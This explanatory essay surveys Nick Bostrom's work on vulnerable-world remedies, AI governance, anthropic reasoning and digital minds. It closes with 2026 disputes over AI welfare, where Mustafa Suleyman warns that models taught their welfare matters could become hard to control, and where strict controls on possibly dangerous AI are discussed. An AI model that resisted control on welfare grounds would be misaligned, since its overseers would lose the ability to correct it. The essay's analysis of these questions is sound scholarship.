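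| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and well-coordinated people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | Greater caution by everyone with access to it |

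Easy nukes would be devastating because so many people could use them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack regardless of the punishment. In a world of 7.6 billion people, that is more than 7,600 attackers. If each successful attack killed a million people, about 1,100 of them would reach the 15% threshold.

The hidden-flaw case has a partial precedent. Scientists correctly calculated that the first nuclear test, in 1945, would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom calls it lucky that they made their mistake in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

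### Surveillance and world government as remedies

Bostrom thinks giving up technology altogether would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gains time, but it fails if destruction stays easier than defence.

Changing people's motives could help if only a few states had the weapon, but it would do little against easy nukes. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation, so Bostrom spreads the odds evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so he suggests it would cut the risk by 5 or 10%.

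Bostrom concludes that only policing and global governance could give general protection against dangerous inventions. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers can then question the wearer or send police. He says this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. On the 2017 figures in his AI policy paper, that is 0.8% of output adjusted for local prices, but 1.3% at market exchange rates.

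Domestic surveillance would not stop a state from striking first, and Bostrom concedes that it could even make war more likely. He therefore also wants a global authority that could ban a weapon and inspect for it. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a solution would be enough.

Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks of these remedies and gives no verdict on whether the world should adopt them. He does warn that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that people might stop saying anything unconventional, and that a bad world government might never let anyone try a better system. He also quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that even after years of lawful use, the system would be difficult to dismantle and too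 powerful in the wrong hands.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use, and that a system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He doesn't estimate how likely the safeguards are to hold. He and his colleagues give reasons for doubt in the AI policy paper, where they warn that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites. The trade-off resembles the one in MacAskill and Assadi's example, where a world government prevents bioterrorism but makes authoritarian rule permanent.

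Bostrom also moves too quickly from the hypothesis to the remedies. He says the reason to adopt them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But the hypothesis would be true even if the first black ball were a thousand years away, and that would be a poor reason to wear a camera now. The case for the remedies also depends on how soon a black ball might appear, how likely they are to stop it, and how much harm they would do in the meantime.

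He is more persuasive about the danger of waiting for a warning. A blogger could turn a published laboratory result into instructions for mass killing within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, so it would be risky to rely on quick cooperation in the next emergency. This supports preparing early, but much of that preparation could be narrow. Bostrom himself suggests starting with measures such as background checks in some biology laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers. They also avoid most of the risk of tyranny, which is a strong reason to try them first.

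### Directions for AI policy

People who disagree about how much freedom, equality or safety matters will not agree on an ideal AI policy. Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever they are now. Suppose someone gives economic equality a weight of X today, and superintelligence would create special circumstances Y. Bostrom and colleagues look for a simple function, f_Y(X), that gives the weight equality should have in those circumstances. A socialist and a libertarian would start from different values of X, but both might have reason to change that weight in the same direction. The result is called a "vector field", a mathematical term for a set of arrows, one at each starting point.

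This only works if the arrows show a pattern. The paper also leaves out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give two rivals more reason to harm each other, but neither would want a policy that told both to do so. The paper groups the remaining advice under four headings.

| Heading | What policy should aim for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress, safe AI, the means to prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination, and little turbulence | Developers who are racing to be first may invest too little in safety |
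| Allocation | Benefits for everyone, at least a little generosity, and continuity | A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk, so she should share the gains |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds, and coordinated decisions about creating new beings | State support for children would collapse if parents could create unlimited digital offspring |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding, fast decisions, and adaptable laws and norms | If an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, consent would no longer be enough to make a deal fair |

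One idea is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. In a very rich world, giving away a small share of income could help people a great deal. Giving everyone $40,000 a year would take only 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. If a state could end world poverty with 0.1% of its income, it matters much more that it gives something than whether it gives 1% or 10%.

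The paper's aims sometimes conflict. A government with the power to stop a doomsday weapon could use the same power to take over, and the paper also aims to avoid needless concentration of power. It doesn't say how to trade one aim against another, and it leaves concrete proposals to later work. It is therefore more useful as a checklist for judging a plan than for choosing between two plans that each meet half of the aims.

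### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and that investors anywhere, including foreign governments, be able to buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. In his most detailed example, a single American "AGI Corp" might let any one foreign country own up to 20% and would spread its data centres over several countries to make the company harder for any government to seize.

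The plan relies on self-interest. Powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend the company's property rights, and rival states that own shares have somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom also trusts established property law more than a new institution designed for AGI. He compares the plan with a national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies like CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium countries formed to run communications satellites. He thinks the international options would be slow to negotiate and unattractive to those now in power.

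He also claims his plan would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while for an American project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

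That comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and shares in a special class, which founders might hold, carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, each in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but the plan doesn't ensure this.

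When Bostrom presented the paper on LessWrong, he described the model as "basically the status quo" and said he was not strongly convinced of it, but wanted people to be able to compare it with other options. According to the explainer *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, some critics replied that the model would change too little and would not deal with rogue AI or misuse. Bostrom answered that governments could add rules for most such problems, though a pause in AI development would need a different proposal.

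Other critics doubted that governments would keep their promises to investors. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely the plan is to happen, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors trust the country to meet its financial commitments. Neither reply is convincing. Secure property rights are his main reason for preferring the plan, so doubts about them also make it less desirable. Lenders who expect the United States to repay its debts may still expect it to seize a company that could decide a war. Bostrom says that AGI companies may be more exposed to seizure than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while destroying jobs.

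The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the plan would reward AI company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replied that governments don't currently tax people for doing that, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following their incentives. He thought moral praise and blame were more suitable, though he would accept higher taxes as long as they weren't close to 100%. This is a fair defence of past investors, but a tax announced now would give later investors advance notice.

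Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a rival proposal that draws heavily on Intelsat, prioritizes giving an international project a monopoly on AGI development and limiting the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. Bostrom's plan guarantees neither. He takes no position on whether one company or several should build AGI, and he expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects for now.

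The plan also falls short of the standard Bostrom helped to set in the AI policy paper. The girl in Azerbaijan would still be exposed to the risk, but she would be sure of a return only if she or someone acting for her bought shares. Otherwise she would depend on taxes, foreign aid or charity. Bostrom suggests that charity might be enough, since a single owner of 1,000 galaxies could give everyone on Earth ten solar systems by parting with 0.1% of them. He concedes that such wealth may never exist, and that people may become less generous in such a changed world.

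## What do the papers on observers and on digital minds argue?

In his work on observers, Bostrom asks what people can infer from the fact that they exist. He thinks the Doomsday argument is inconclusive. This argument is a prediction of an early end to humanity, based on little more than the number of people born so far. In later work, he and the researcher Carl Shulman argue that digital minds (minds that run on computers) could have stronger claims to resources than humans do, but that both could flourish if they shared those resources.

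### Reasoning from one's own existence

In his thesis, Bostrom applies the lesson of the fishing net to life on other planets. People would observe that intelligent life evolved on Earth whether such life arises on most Earth-like planets or on almost none, provided it arises somewhere. Even a telepathic survey of every alien species wouldn't show which is true, because it would reach only planets where intelligent life had evolved.

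To handle such cases, Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption, which holds that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the group with which they should compare themselves. Cosmologists need something like this assumption. In a vast enough universe, a black hole somewhere will probably produce a brain with any given experience, as Neil Manson notes in a 2003 review of *Anthropic Bias*. So almost any theory of such a universe predicts that somebody sees what astronomers on Earth see. Under the self-sampling assumption, what astronomers see can still count as evidence, because the assumption favours theories on which most observers see it over theories on which only a few deluded observers do.

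Under the rival self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for theories with more observers. If one theory implies ten times as many observers as another, the person's existence multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by ten.

### The Doomsday argument

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom compares the argument to drawing a ball from one of two urns. One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball number 7 from it. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the urn is almost certainly the small one.

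Now suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that the two totals start out equally likely. A person alive today has a birth rank (a place in the order of all human births) of about 100 billion. Under self-sampling, the chance of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger, which is 1,000 times lower. The probability of the smaller total therefore rises from 50% to

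1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1) = 99.9%.

The exact rank makes no difference as long as it falls within both totals. Bostrom's own example uses a rank of 60 billion and starts the smaller total at a 5% chance, which rises to 98%.

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. Leslie stresses that it only shifts probabilities. Someone who starts extremely confident in a long future may remain fairly confident, and people can still improve their chances by working to prevent extinction.

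The physicist Richard Gott published a cruder version in 1993. He reasoned that if there is nothing special about the moment when someone observes a thing, there is a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For 60 billion past births, this gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future births. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores whatever else people know. For example, a terrorist outside Stonehenge with a truck full of explosives should not expect the monument to last for centuries just because it is old.

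Even if the argument works, it predicts how many people will be born, not when humanity will end. If the population shrank or people lived much longer, humanity could last for millions of years without many more births.

Self-indication exactly cancels the argument. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so a person's existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. The person's early birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which restores even odds. In the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom lists several authors who reached this reply independently, and complains that none of self-indication's supporters had yet confronted the main objections.

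He calls one of those objections the Presumptuous Philosopher. In his example, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is right. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the more populous theory a trillion times more likely. Bostrom finds this absurd. He also objects, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom*, that self-indication would make people certain by reasoning alone that the universe is infinite.

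The physicist Ken Olum defended self-indication in 2002 and accepted the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2003 that self-indication remains unacceptable. The same year, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it by arguing that the Doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank. He thought this answered the objection. If coming from this particular region of the universe is evidence for the less populous theory, he argued, it can offset the presumptuous philosopher's bias towards the more populous one. Bostrom answered that everyone comes from some region, so this would give all observers the same reason to favour the less populous theory, whatever they saw.

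A later forum post, *Solving the Doomsday argument*, treats the two assumptions as correct answers to different questions. Suppose history runs many times, and half of the runs are short. Each run contains exactly one person with a birth rank of 100 billion, so half of the people with that rank live in short histories. This makes the self-indication answer look less strange, but someone who lives in only one history still has to decide which question to ask.

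### Bostrom's way out

Self-sampling also has absurd results. Suppose Adam and Eve are the first two humans and know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. Under self-sampling, they would then be extraordinarily unlikely to find themselves the first two, so they should be almost certain that she won't conceive, whatever they know about biology. That conclusion is as presumptuous as the one Bostrom's philosopher draws, so the objection to self-indication is a poor reason to prefer plain self-sampling.

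Bostrom agrees that plain self-sampling needs replacing. In *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book, he divides each life into brief "observer-moments" and applies the self-sampling assumption to those. He illustrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where he can see his beard. A man who sees that his beard is black must then judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

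If each hour counts as one observer-moment, tails produces two moments and heads produces four. In both cases, the man knows that he has a black beard in exactly one moment. If all the moments belong to the same reference class, that moment is half of the class on tails and a quarter on heads. The man should therefore favour tails by two to one. This is a small-scale version of the Doomsday argument, since it favours the smaller population.

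Bostrom argues that the man may put his moment in the light in a different reference class from the moments in the dark. If that class contains only moments in which someone knows he has a black beard, the share of such moments is 100% whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 50%.

An obvious objection is that the man, while in the dark, would have said that a black beard favours tails by two to one, so it seems he must say the same once he sees it. Bostrom replies that the man has also lost some information, because he can no longer truthfully think "I am now in the dark". His earlier estimates applied to a different moment, so he doesn't have to keep them.

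Bostrom shows that the reference class must include more than moments that feel exactly the same. Otherwise, any theory on which somebody sees what astronomers see would fit the evidence equally well, so cosmologists couldn't use that evidence to choose between such theories. He gives no complete rule for choosing the class, and he concedes that people who can accept the conclusion about Adam and Eve may go on using a single class for everyone.

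This is why Bostrom calls the Doomsday argument inconclusive rather than refuted. He shows that a rational person can reject it, but his case depends partly on treating its strange results as a reason to choose a different reference class, so someone who doesn't find them strange has no reason to follow him.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

The same dispute affects estimates of natural risks. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people may underestimate the risk of some kinds of catastrophe because observers could not have evolved soon after one. Bostrom notes that the paper won the journal *Risk Analysis*'s best paper award for that year.

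For example, suppose that giant asteroids hit 50 out of 100 Earth-like planets, and that observers later evolve on all 50 that escaped but on only five of those hit. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, will have an impact in their past, although the true rate was 50%. Observers who took their own planet's history as typical would think impacts are much rarer than they are.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024). Thomas accepts that nobody could look back on a catastrophe that wiped out all life, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

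Whether the shadow exists depends on which assumption one uses. On a safer theory than the asteroid theory above, only one planet in 100 is hit. Under self-sampling, in a universe with many planets, observers would have a 91% chance of finding no past impact on the dangerous theory and a 99.9% chance on the safer one, so a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. Self-indication also favours the safer theory because it leaves more observers alive, about 99 per 100 planets instead of 55. Together, these two effects favour the safer theory by 99 to 50. An ordinary statistician would get the same ratio from a clean record on a randomly chosen planet, so the shadow disappears under self-indication.

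Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found evidence that partly avoids the problem for disasters, such as a physics experiment gone wrong, that could destroy Earth and everything near it. We can't conclude from Earth's survival that such disasters are rare. But if they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are uncommon.

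### Digital minds with stronger claims than humans

Bostrom suggests in *Observation Selection Theory* that a mind on a faster computer has more observer-moments per second. Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to welfare in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that if a digital mind lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, how much it gains from staying alive depends on the thousand subjective years rather than the one calendar year.

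Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A "super-patient" has higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. A super-beneficiary could have the same moral status as a human and still have a better claim to a scarce resource, because it would gain more from it. In an early draft, they used the term "utility monsters", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for imaginary beings that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to them. They later dropped the term as potentially offensive.

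The paper describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. The two simplest are copying and needing fewer resources to run. Through copying, a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. And if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

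Designers could also remove boredom, which limits human pleasure, or create pleasures stronger than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. If welfare means getting what one wants, creating a mind with high welfare is easier still, since designers could build one whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied.

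The many routes make the argument robust, but they all assume that digital minds can have welfare. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, also points out a confusion: the definition of a super-beneficiary concerns how much one individual gains, whereas copying only increases the number of individuals. This matters to anyone who denies that many small claims can add up to outweigh one person's large claim. The paper's conclusion still holds for a utilitarian, who adds the claims together.

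### Terms of coexistence

A simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom argue that more ordinary principles also create problems. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a human, rapid copying would push the payment below what a human needs to live. If digital minds could each vote, they would soon control taxes and property law.

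On a strict person-affecting view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, but once they exist, their interests count like anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom add that this view would also give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might think it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The 90% figure is a guess that depends on humans caring much more about how well they live than about who controls the rest of the universe.

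Philosophers have had trouble justifying any human share of resources on grounds of welfare alone. Suppose the resources for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human raises both total and average welfare, and repeating the step eventually leaves no humans. One response is to give extra welfare less value in a group that already has a lot. If value grows with the square root of a group's welfare, and super-beneficiaries use resources 10,000 times more efficiently, the best human share is 0.01%, the same as in the paper. If value grows with the logarithm, it is about half. This method can justify keeping humans, but their share depends almost entirely on the formula, and the method also needs a way to decide which groups count.

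The compromise would be hard to maintain. To help it last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting copying, and point out that humans would accept similar limits if they could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. People who copied themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect the arrangement, including its guarantees for humans.

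They acknowledge that it may be wrong to design minds to consent. They reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. This justifies choosing an AI's preferences, but it doesn't show that a mind's agreement means much when its designers built it to agree. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard.

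### The more contested proposals

Bostrom and Shulman's 2023 paper is a long list of claims that they put forward "very tentatively". One of the most disputed is that the right kind of computation can produce consciousness whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Philosophers such as John Searle deny that running a program is enough. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, and they think it is unclear whether existing AI systems are conscious to some degree.

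Bostrom and Shulman argue partly by comparison with animals. An AI agent in a simulated body could learn to avoid damage, protect an injured limb and look for a virtual painkiller, which are signs that researchers use to identify pain in animals. Bostrom and Shulman admit that an agent could do all this while lacking some essential internal feature. Their description of AI's abilities is out of date. They wrote when GPT-3 was among the largest models, and said that AI was capable of only rudimentary long-term planning.

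Several of their practical proposals would be controversial even among people who accept that digital minds matter:

- Developers should store enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems later, perhaps spending about 0.1% of the cost of running them.
- Society should be able to inspect privately owned computers that could house digital minds, because an owner could secretly imprison or torture them.
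- If people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, governments must either restrict their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

Bostrom and Shulman say that current training methods "would be extremely unethical if used on humans", because the AIs don't consent and are frequently replaced. But in 2023 they thought it was too early to call for government regulation, and preferred research and voluntary steps by AI companies.

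In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host" of advanced civilisations, simulators or gods whose preferences dominate the cosmos, and that humans should build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. He adds that the host may dislike delays that make it much more likely that humans never build superintelligence.

The religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, in *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), takes the paper as evidence that it is incoherent to expect a superhuman future while denying that anything like God exists. A 2026 forum critique, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, breaks the case into assumptions that each depend on the ones before. For example, the civilisations must be able to coordinate, have stable preferences about the whole cosmos, and give humans some reason to obey. The critique also objects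 that humility towards the host gives little practical help to people who don't know its norms. That is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to base AI policy on the paper, since very different hosts could want opposite things.

### The dispute over AI welfare in practice

AI companies now have to decide how to act while these questions remain open. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research, as Business Standard reported in "Can AI 'feel' pain?" (October 2026). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

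Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's "Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings..." (December 2026). He fears that models will become very hard to control if their developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

This second objection is stronger because it would hold even if models could suffer. But it applies to what developers teach their models, and developers can set rules for how customers behave or store old systems without teaching a model anything. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could keep strict controls on a possibly dangerous AI now, preserve a copy, and compensate it once that was safe.
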